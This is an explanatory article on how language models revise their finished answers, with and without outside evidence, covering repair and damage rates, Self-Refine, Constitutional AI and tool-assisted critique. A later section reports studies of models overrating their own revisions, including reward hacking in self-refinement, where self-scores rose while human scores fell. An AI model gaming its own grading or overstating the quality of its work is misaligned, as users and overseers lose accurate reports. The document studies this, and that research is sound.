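# Revising a language model's finished answer, with and without outside evidence

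## What a revision round is and when it can raise accuracy

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The user supplies a prompt, which may include a question, instructions and other material, and the model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

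Language models get some answers wrong, and there are many methods for correcting them. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey, sorts these methods by whether the correction happens during training, while the model is writing, or after the answer is complete. A revision round belongs to the last group and is one cycle in which a complete answer is criticized and the model then rewrites it.

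### Answer, critique, rewrite

A revision round has three steps, which the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) calls initial response, feedback and refinement. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is asked whether 1.11 or 1.9 is bigger and answers 1.11. In the second step, a new prompt shows a model the question and this answer and asks it to find faults. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the critic to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, to flag an error only if it can identify a specific one, and not to write a new answer yet. A good critique would point out that 1.9 is 1.90, and that 90 hundredths are more than 11 hundredths. The third prompt passes this critique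 back and asks for a new answer, which should now be 1.9.

A revision round can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the first answer had been 1.9, the critique might have contained the objection that 11 is greater than 9, and the rewrite would have been wrong. Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how often each kind of change happens.

Many systems combine the critique with the rewriting prompt, and many repeat the round several times. Re-checking an answer inside one long chain of reasoning is a different procedure. A chain of reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards a final answer, so there is no finished answer yet to give back to the model.

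The criticism can come from the model that produced the answer, which is called self-critique, or from a tool, a person or a second language model. A tool might be a compiler that rejects a program or a database that lists a different value. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) compares test results, compiler messages, human comments and a "simple" kind of feedback on the same 394 repair tasks. Comments from a second language model are hard to classify as outside evidence, because they come from outside but are still a model's opinion, and that model may make the same mistakes as the first.

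An external signal is information about an answer that does not come from the model's own judgement, such as a test result or a proof checker's verdict. Intrinsic self-correction is revision without one. For example, in the experiments in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), the prompt contains the question, the model's previous answer and an instruction to reconsider, with no retrieved document, tool output or hint about whether the answer was right. Other papers use "self" more loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement even if it uses outside verifiers, critics or teacher models, as long as it runs without continuous human supervision. Two papers on "self-correction" may therefore describe quite different experiments.

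### The accuracy rule

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and gets a share *a* of them right. The repair rate *p* is the share of wrong answers that a round makes right, and the damage rate *q* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After the round, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

accuracy after one round = *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*p*

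Subtracting the starting accuracy leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*p* − *aq*. The round helps only if this change is positive, which requires *p*/*q* to be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a revision round has a repair rate of 0.20 and a damage rate of 0.05. On average, the round fixes 2 of the 10 wrong answers and breaks 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so the score falls to 87.5. The repair rate is four times the damage rate, but at this starting accuracy it would have to be nine times as high just to keep the score at 90, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

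Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the rule holds exactly for any set of answers graded before and after revision. The required ratio of repair rate to damage rate rises steeply with initial accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that damages more than one in nineteen correct answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

Zhang measured the two rates for 29 open models. Two of the results illustrate the point, one from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the other from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

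| Case | Right before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Repair rate needed to break even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 45.6% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but only it lost accuracy, because it started with many more right answers. A reported gain from revision therefore means little unless the starting accuracy is also reported.

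*Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, by Liu and Meng, uses the same rule to determine which models should revise at all. Revision lowered accuracy for four of the seven models tested, including GPT-5. Only o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided a loss, and only they had damage rates below half a percent.

### Repeated rounds

If the rates stay the same from round to round, the rule can be applied repeatedly. In the worked example, the score falls from 90 to 87.5, then 85.6, then 84.2. It approaches the point where repairs and damage balance, which is *p*/(*p* + *q*), here 0.20/0.25, or 80. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *p* − *q*, here 0.75. A model that started at 60 would rise towards the same 80. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, derive this limit from a model with two states, correct and wrong, and conclude that rounds help only if the starting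 accuracy is below it, which is equivalent to the break-even condition.

The same algebra can also give grounds for optimism about revision. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies it to hard problems, where a round seldom corrects a wrong answer but may spoil a right one even less often. If each round corrects 2% of wrong answers and spoils 0.2% of right ones, accuracy approaches about 91%, though it takes about thirty rounds to get halfway there from its starting value.

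Constant rates are an idealisation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, estimated the rates from a single round and found that the predicted curve followed the measured one closely over five rounds, so the idealisation is not a bad one over short runs. They also concede that what happens in self-correction can be much more complex. There are good reasons to expect trouble:

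- The easy errors go first. If some wrong answers are simple slips and others reflect a misunderstanding, early rounds fix the slips and the repair rate falls. A comparison between models hints at something similar: in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate model, at 94%, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker ones repaired 26.8% and 29.1%.
- Judgement can get worse with repetition. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less and less able to recognise the correct answers that were still in the loop.
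- The rates depend on the questions and the instructions. Reitich found that rates pooled over five difficulty levels of arithmetic predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 points on the same mixture, but missed by 7.1 points on average when the test set held only one level. Zhang tried five wordings of the revision prompt on 11 models, and the more forceful ones added more damage than repair.

So *p* and *q* describe a model with a particular prompt on a particular kind of question, not the model alone.

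The measured effect of revision can be misleading because a grading program marks a reply wrong if it can't find a final answer in it. If the first reply is cut off at the length limit and the second finishes with the right answer, the grader counts a correction, even though revision may not have changed the model's answer. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Calibration Floor* by taking reasoning the models had already written and forcing it to end in a readable answer. This closed a median 71% of the gap between the raw effect of revision and the effect among answers that were readable both times. In five smaller tests on two much larger models, the raw gain was as high as 27.5 points, but there was no net gain among answers readable both times.

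### Deciding which answers to revise

The rule so far assumes that every answer gets revised. A checker that picks out suspicious answers changes the sum. Let *h* be the share of wrong answers it flags and *f* the share of right answers it flags by mistake. If only flagged answers go back for revision, then

accuracy after one round = *a*(1 − *fq*) + (1 − *a*)*hp*

A perfect checker flags all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. In the worked example it removes the 4.5 losses, keeps the 2 repairs and gives 92. A mediocre one, which flags half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, yields 1 repair and 0.45 losses, for a score of 90.55. That is a small gain, but the same revisions without a checker cost 2.5 points. (The sum assumes that flagged answers are as easy to repair, and as easy to damage, as the rest.)

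Experimenters can simulate a perfect checker by using oracle labels, the known correct answers, to decide whether to stop revising. Revision then cannot damage a correct answer, and with a constant repair rate the score can only rise towards 100. Someone with a new question has no such labels, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Some real checkers come close. A sound checker is a program that never accepts an answer that violates the stated rules, although those rules may omit something the user wanted. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they try only certain inputs, so graders often keep some tests hidden from the program's author, whether human or model.

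*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) shows how much revision depends on detecting errors. The researchers asked four models about chemical compounds, checked each claim against reference databases, and gave the model the correct value whenever a claim failed the check. For molecular formulas, 22% of the models' stated answers were initially wrong. The check caught 82% of these errors and the models fixed 97% of those caught, which predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%. The measured rate was 4%. Across the kinds of claim studied, the models fixed 80 to 97% of the errors that were caught, but the share caught ranged from 19 to 94%.

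### New evidence and new computation

Repair was easy in that experiment because the database gave the model a fact it had lacked. An external signal of this kind is new evidence, whereas self-critique only adds computation on the question, the model's own knowledge and the text it already has. A failed test also counts as new evidence. In principle the model could have traced the program by hand, but the test shows what the program actually did, regardless of the model's prediction.

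Polat and colleagues show where the difference matters. The models had partly learned formation energies but recalled them unreliably. For this property, drawing eight answers and choosing among them left an error rate of 21%, slightly lower than the 24% left by correction from the database. If a model had never learned the formula of a rare compound, no number of attempts would contain the right answer. A second detector, which looked for disagreement between repeated answers, raised the share of formation-energy errors caught from 19% to about 94%. Accuracy did not improve, because the detector flagged errors without supplying the right values. Self-critique with no tools made 55 correct formation energies wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones.

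New computation can still help where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, multiplying two factors of a large number to check them is much quicker than finding them. A model that judges its answers better than it produces them has some unused ability, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures with the generation-verification gap. To calculate it, one samples many answers from a model, has a model score them, and keeps the high-scoring answers or gives them more weight. The gap is the average quality of the answers after this filtering minus the average before it. If 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of the kept ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever higher weights tend to go to better answers.

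On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found no positive gap for the smallest models with almost every scoring method. With a suitable scoring method, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with the amount of computation used in training. Most models showed no gain on information retrieval, where they usually lack a needed fact. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that size mattered. Small models often turned correct solutions into wrong ones, while models with about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more made better use of feedback.

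A revision round may not help even when the gap is positive, because unlike filtering, it also rewrites the good answers. A model can also detect an error and fail to fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but repaired 26.8%.

### The same number of attempts

Three rounds of Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answer, take seven calls to the model: one for the first answer, then two per round for the critique and the rewrite. If the last answer is better than the first, the critiques may have helped, or the model may simply have had more chances. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) argues that the fair comparison is with seven independent attempts at the question. Because calls differ in length, Mirzaei matches the methods on the number of tokens they generate, including critiques, rather than on the number of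 calls.

Self-consistency is one of two standard ways to use the same amount of computation without revision. It samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, the most common of seven answers is right at least 71% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, that figure falls to 29%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling reduces random variation but can leave a shared, systematic error untouched. Even so, self-consistency is hard to beat. Mirzaei compared seven prompting methods with it on mathematics problems, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in 36 comparisons no method was reliably better for the same amount of computation.

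Blind resampling, the other alternative, means asking the original question again without showing the model its earlier attempt. It suits tasks such as programming, where two good answers rarely match word for word, so a majority vote can't choose between them. It also avoids anchoring, the tendency to nearly copy an earlier attempt that is in the prompt. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) recommends comparing every design that uses feedback against blind resampling, with the same number of generated outputs for each.

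The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion about whether revision helps. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model up to eight further tries at programs that had failed their tests. With the failed program and the test output in the prompt, the model solved 68.8% of tasks, 12.2 points more than with no retry. Blind resampling, which left both out of the prompt, solved 74.9% with the same number of tries. In both arms the tests decided when the model could stop, so comparing the two measures what the model gained from reading the feedback, not the value of having tests.

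## Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answer

Self-Refine is the best-known revision loop that uses no outside evidence. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested it on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. The gains were very large on tasks such as dialogue but almost zero on mathematics.

### The algorithm

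Self-Refine uses a single model, with no extra training, to write, criticise and rewrite an answer. Each step has its own prompt, which contains a few worked examples of that step.

1. The model receives the writing prompt and the user's input *x*, and produces a first draft, *y*₀.
2. The same model receives the criticising prompt, the input and the current draft, and writes feedback. The worked examples demonstrate feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change.
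3. The program checks a stop rule. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal such as a score.
4. Otherwise the model receives the rewriting prompt, the input and every draft and piece of feedback so far, and writes the next draft. The loop returns to step 2.

If *M* is the model and ‖ joins pieces of text, steps 2 and 4 are

*fb*ₜ = *M*(criticising prompt ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ)

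*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(rewriting prompt ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *fb*₀ ‖ … ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *fb*ₜ)

The critic receives only the latest draft, while the rewriter receives the whole history of drafts and feedback, which is meant to keep it from repeating earlier mistakes.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *N*. Its first draft adds them one at a time. The model then criticizes this draft as slow because it uses brute force, and recommends the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2. Its second draft is a single line that computes the formula.

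The algorithm returns the last draft, but a rewrite can improve one quality and worsen another. In an acronym-writing task, the model scored its four successive attempts for one title 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For acronyms and dialogue, Madaan and colleagues therefore returned the draft the model had scored highest. They excluded the first draft in the dialogue task.

### Results by task

| Task | Measure | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Self-Refine | Gain, GPT-4 | Gain, ChatGPT | Gain, GPT-3.5 |
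|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Votes of a model judge | 25.4 | 74.6 | 49.2 | 19.8 | 27.2 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Votes of a model judge | 3.8 | 36.2 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 21.6 |
| Text using 20–30 given words | Coverage of the words | 15.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 |
| Code readability | Well-named variables, according to GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 28.8 | 35.4 | 13.9 |
| Acronyms for titles | Votes of a model judge | 30.4 | 56.0 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
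| Making code faster | Programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In the three rows with votes, the judge saw both outputs and picked the better one, so the figures are shares of those votes, not separate scores from before and after revision. GPT-4's 25.4% and 74.6% in dialogue add up to 100%, and two equally good sets of replies would have received 50% each.

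Similar caution applies to the sentiment row. The judge had no preference in 60% of GPT-4's comparisons. Most first drafts also succeeded at the task. When GPT-3.5 had to turn reviews negative, a standard sentiment classifier accepted 92% of its first drafts and 93.6% of the refined ones. Self-Refine mainly made the sentiment more intense. One worked example in the rewriting prompt includes an instruction to make a review more negative even though it is already as negative as it can get.

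Most of the improvement tended to come early. Averaged over the three models, the code optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two. The word-coverage score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. The sentiment reversal score rose more evenly, from 33.9 to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8.

Madaan and colleagues tested how much the feedback contributed by replacing it with a generic remark, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or by having the model rewrite its answer with no feedback.

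| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best every time, but it beat generic feedback by a large margin only on sentiment. On code, ChatGPT scored 23.9 without revision, and about a quarter of the total gain over that score came from rewriting without any critique.

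### Why mathematics barely moved

Madaan and colleagues attribute Self-Refine's difficulty with mathematics to the model's failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, though it got about 25% of the problems wrong. If the 94% holds for the whole test set, ChatGPT flagged at most about a quarter of its wrong answers.

Self-Refine then used oracle labels, so that the model revised only wrong answers. The main text puts the gain at more than 5 points, but the appendix lists 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and less than 1 for GPT-4. Since correct answers were left alone, these gains mean that GPT-3.5 fixed only 13% of its wrong answers and ChatGPT only 6%. Missed errors are therefore only part of the explanation. Even when the label had identified a wrong answer, the model seldom managed to find the mistake and correct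 it.

In a manual review of 35 failed revisions in code and mathematics, bad feedback also caused most of the failures. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the rewrite applied it incorrectly.

Another result in the appendix suggests that a bad draft can hold back a better model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could not run the loop itself. It often repeated its draft or generated an invented conversation. When ChatGPT gave the feedback and rewrote Vicuna's drafts, accuracy on mathematics rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but this was still well below the 74.8% that ChatGPT scored when it solved the problems from scratch.

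In most of the other tasks, a model can see what is wrong with a draft by reading it. It can notice that a reply is dull, or find the missing words by comparing its text with the list, though later researchers eliminated the gain on the word-list task by stating the requirement more clearly in the first prompt. To find an error in a solution, however, a model has to redo at least part of the problem with the same abilities that produced the error.

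### Can a model mark its own work?

Many of the large gains were measured using a language model's preferences. Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences matched human ones at rates of 68 to 82%, depending on the task. In their blind human evaluation of GPT-4's dialogue replies, people preferred the refined version in 54% of cases and the first draft in 16%, with 30% ties. This 38-point lead is smaller than the 49 points from the model judge, but the improvement still looks real. However, the human judges were the researchers themselves, and they may have recognized the refined replies because these were generally more elaborate.

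In another test, human judges preferred a single refined output to all four independent first drafts from ChatGPT. Four rounds of Self-Refine can take nine calls to the model, so the four drafts still took less computation to produce.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models overrate their own revisions. They define self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its output and the output's true score. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba and three other languages, marked the translations and revised them for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if they gave it a higher mark. A perfect translation scores 0, and a translation loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. On Yoruba, a human marker found no measurable improvement after ten rounds in the translations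 of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Gemini, while GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points.

In one example, the original sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4 instead wrote about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions changed little more than the opening words, from "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently". The score GPT-4 gave its own answer rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score began and ended at −11.

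Some of this inflation would appear even without favouritism. If a model's marks contain random errors, keeping the higher-marked version tends to select versions whose marks are too high. But Xu and colleagues also found signs of a real preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each reword another system's translations in its own style. The quality fell, but the models' marks became more generous relative to the true quality.

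The revisions did make the translations more fluent. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar result for literary translation by nine models, where refinement improved fluency, style and terminology more reliably than faithfulness to the original.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied essays, which have no reference text to compare with. One model both scored and revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, and human readers scored every version by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores were rising by the end.

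A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. But a separate judge may not be an easy remedy, because the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw only the latest draft or feedback and their bias still grew.

Translations improved more, and kept improving, when Xu and colleagues gave the models feedback from a separate program that had access to a correct translation. The program reported the place, type and severity of each error but not the correction. The score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two rounds.

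### Constitutional AI

The critique-and-rewrite step is slightly older than Self-Refine. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used it to make training data for a less harmful assistant. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Refine as building on that work.

The procedure starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then follows a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Following a second instruction, it rewrites the reply to remove the harmful content, and now advises against breaking into the wifi.

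Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, the "constitution", and drew one at random for each round of critique and revision. They collected four successive revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts. They then trained a model on the prompts and revised replies, without the critiques, along with ordinary helpful answers. They wanted the trained model to give the revised kind of reply straight away, without a loop. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices served as the training signal.

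A separate model trained on human preferences scored the revisions. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers inspected the revisions and found that the first one had almost always removed most of the harm.

The researchers also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models did better with the critique, but it made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers. For that model, the instruction to remove harmful content seems to account for most of the improvement. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

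A model trained on revised answers can also learn their faults. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%, but helpfulness also dropped by 9.8%. The trained model sometimes ended its replies by repeating the same polite sentences over and over, which Zhang traced to revised replies in the training data that contained strings of repeated emojis.

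### Results with newer models

Self-critique remains unreliable in newer models. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 problems in law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. Between the first answer and the fifth, the models' scores changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, 31.3%, up from 29.5%.

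Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% by the fifth answer when given the complete checklist. When models received only half of the items as feedback, they fixed the faults those items covered and struggled with the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise but often can't tell what needs revising. That fits the split between tasks in Self-Refine, but the checklist also adds information. The researchers derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the solution.

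In *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), Wan, Zhou and colleagues ran one round of Self-Refine on five puzzle and mathematics tasks. Average accuracy fell from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Only GPT-4o improved, from 34% to 36%.

The worst case for DeepSeek-R1 was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, because the round of Self-Refine corrected a third of the wrong answers but broke 45% of the right ones. Self-critique can therefore fail even when one line of arithmetic is enough to check an answer. Wan and colleagues were comparing Self-Refine with their own method, which restates the task in general terms instead of criticising the answer, and they may have put less effort into tuning Self-Refine.

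Some evidence, mostly from small models, favours critiques. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a separate critique before the rewrite improved results in most settings and helped Qwen2.5-1.5B the most. That model's score rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and it solved two of the 30 problems in a 2025 competition instead of none. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that critiques helped small models more than large ones.

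## The same loop without the answer key

Self-Refine barely changed mathematics scores unless it used oracle labels to revise only the wrong answers. Papers on other 2023 methods reported larger gains on reasoning problems, but their experiments also used oracle labels. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the loop without labels in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. After two rounds, every model they tested scored lower on every benchmark than it had with its first answers.

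### With and without oracle labels

Huang and colleagues started from two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, which both used oracle labels to decide when to stop. RCI's reported gains were about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 points on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

The first prompt asks the question as usual. The second is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the third asks the model to improve its answer based on those problems. In one successful case, GPT-3.5 had to calculate the cost of gift bags for a party. The host invites 16 people, expects a quarter of them not to come, and so needs 0.75 bags per invited guest at $2 each. The model first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. On review, it identified the mistake and answered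 $24.

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. The other models answered a random 200 from each, so each question counts for half a percentage point in their scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also answered 100 HotpotQA questions from memory. These questions require combining several facts.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
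|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
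| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

The review prompt for GPT-3.5 implies that the answer has problems, which may explain some of the damage. For GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, the researchers used a neutral prompt, telling the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect, and tried two other wordings. In the gentlest, they asked the model only to verify its answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo's score then fell by half a point on each benchmark, or one question in 200, so the result for the newest model in the study is closer to "no gain" than to "harm". Llama-2 still lost about 20 points on each benchmark with that wording.

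### Why the stop rule produced gains

In the accuracy rule, stopping at the correct answer sets the damage rate to zero, so any repair at all counts as a gain.

GPT-4 got 9 of its 200 GSM8K problems wrong. With oracle labels, it fixed 4 of them, a repair rate of 44%. Without the labels, it could also change its 191 right answers, which outnumbered the wrong ones 21 to 1. Even if it still repaired 44% of its errors, breaking more than about 2% of its right answers would lower its score. It finished with 13 fewer right answers than it started with.

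On a multiple-choice test, the stop rule can raise scores without any reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program replaces each wrong answer with a random untried option and stops when the answer matches the key. In two rounds, it would fix half of the wrong answers, raising GPT-3.5's initial score of 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% when it revised its own answers with the same stop rule.

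Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K problems (by coincidence, also its accuracy after two rounds). More of its changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but the net loss was only 1.2 points, or about 16 problems. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to be somewhat relevant to the question, so a model that doubts its first choice can easily find another that looks reasonable.

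The researchers conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suggest a more general reason: a well-trained model's first answer should already be its best, so asking it for criticism adds nothing useful and may distract it. That argument seems too strong, because a sampled answer is only one of many the model could have given, and some answers are easier to check than to find.

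### Debate and a fuller first prompt

Huang and colleagues ran two more comparisons, and revision did worse in both. The first tested debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. An earlier study had reported large gains from debate on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full test set with three copies of GPT-3.5 and compared debate with self-consistency. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

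| Responses per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

The second round of debate used three more responses and brought no improvement, while adding three more independent answers to the vote raised its score by 2.9 points. The researchers see debate as another way of voting, in which the models choose the winner instead of a count. It is probably a worse way because copies that have read each other's answers no longer make independent errors.

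The other comparison used Self-Refine's word-list task. The original first prompt didn't clearly require the model to use all the given words, but the critique prompt asked which ones were missing, so part of the gain could have come from making the requirement clear. In a rerun with GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then added to the first prompt an instruction to include all the words. Coverage rose to 81.8% in a single call, and revising those texts lowered it to 75.1%.

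### CRITIC, which adds search results and program output

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) kept the loop but added outside evidence to the critique. For a factual question, the model writes an answer, then a search query to check it. The system runs the query on Google and pastes up to 400 characters from the top page into the prompt. The model writes a new answer after at most seven searches, and the loop runs for up to three rounds. For mathematics, the model's answer is a short Python program, and the critique includes the program's result or error message.

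To find out how much the tools mattered, they repeated the procedure without them. In the factual tasks, the model then had to make up the evidence itself. They also ran an oracle version, with tools, that revised only wrong answers. The table gives ChatGPT's results. The first three rows are factual questions, scored by how well the words of the answer match a reference answer. The other rows give the percentage of problems solved.

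| Benchmark | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | With tool and oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

Search helped with facts. The average gain was 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. For text-davinci-003, an older model, the gains were 5.6 points and zero. We would expect this if the model lacked the fact and the web page supplied it.

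The tool mattered much less in mathematics. ChatGPT gained 5.7 points on GSM8K with the interpreter and 4.5 without it, and 14 points on TabMWP with it and 12 without. Running a program shows what it computes, but a program based on a misreading of the problem also runs and produces a number, so the model still has to judge whether that number makes sense.

The gains without the interpreter are harder to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' results. The answers were programs rather than written solutions, and CRITIC's critique prompts contain worked examples. These examples may have given the model information about the task that its first prompt left out, as in the word-list experiment. The gains were also unreliable, as text-davinci-003 lost 1.8 points on GSM8K without the interpreter.

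Even with tools, oracle labels doubled ChatGPT's gain on GSM8K, from 5.7 points to 11.4. If revision fixed about 41% of the wrong answers both with and without the labels, then revising every answer broke roughly 8% of the right ones.

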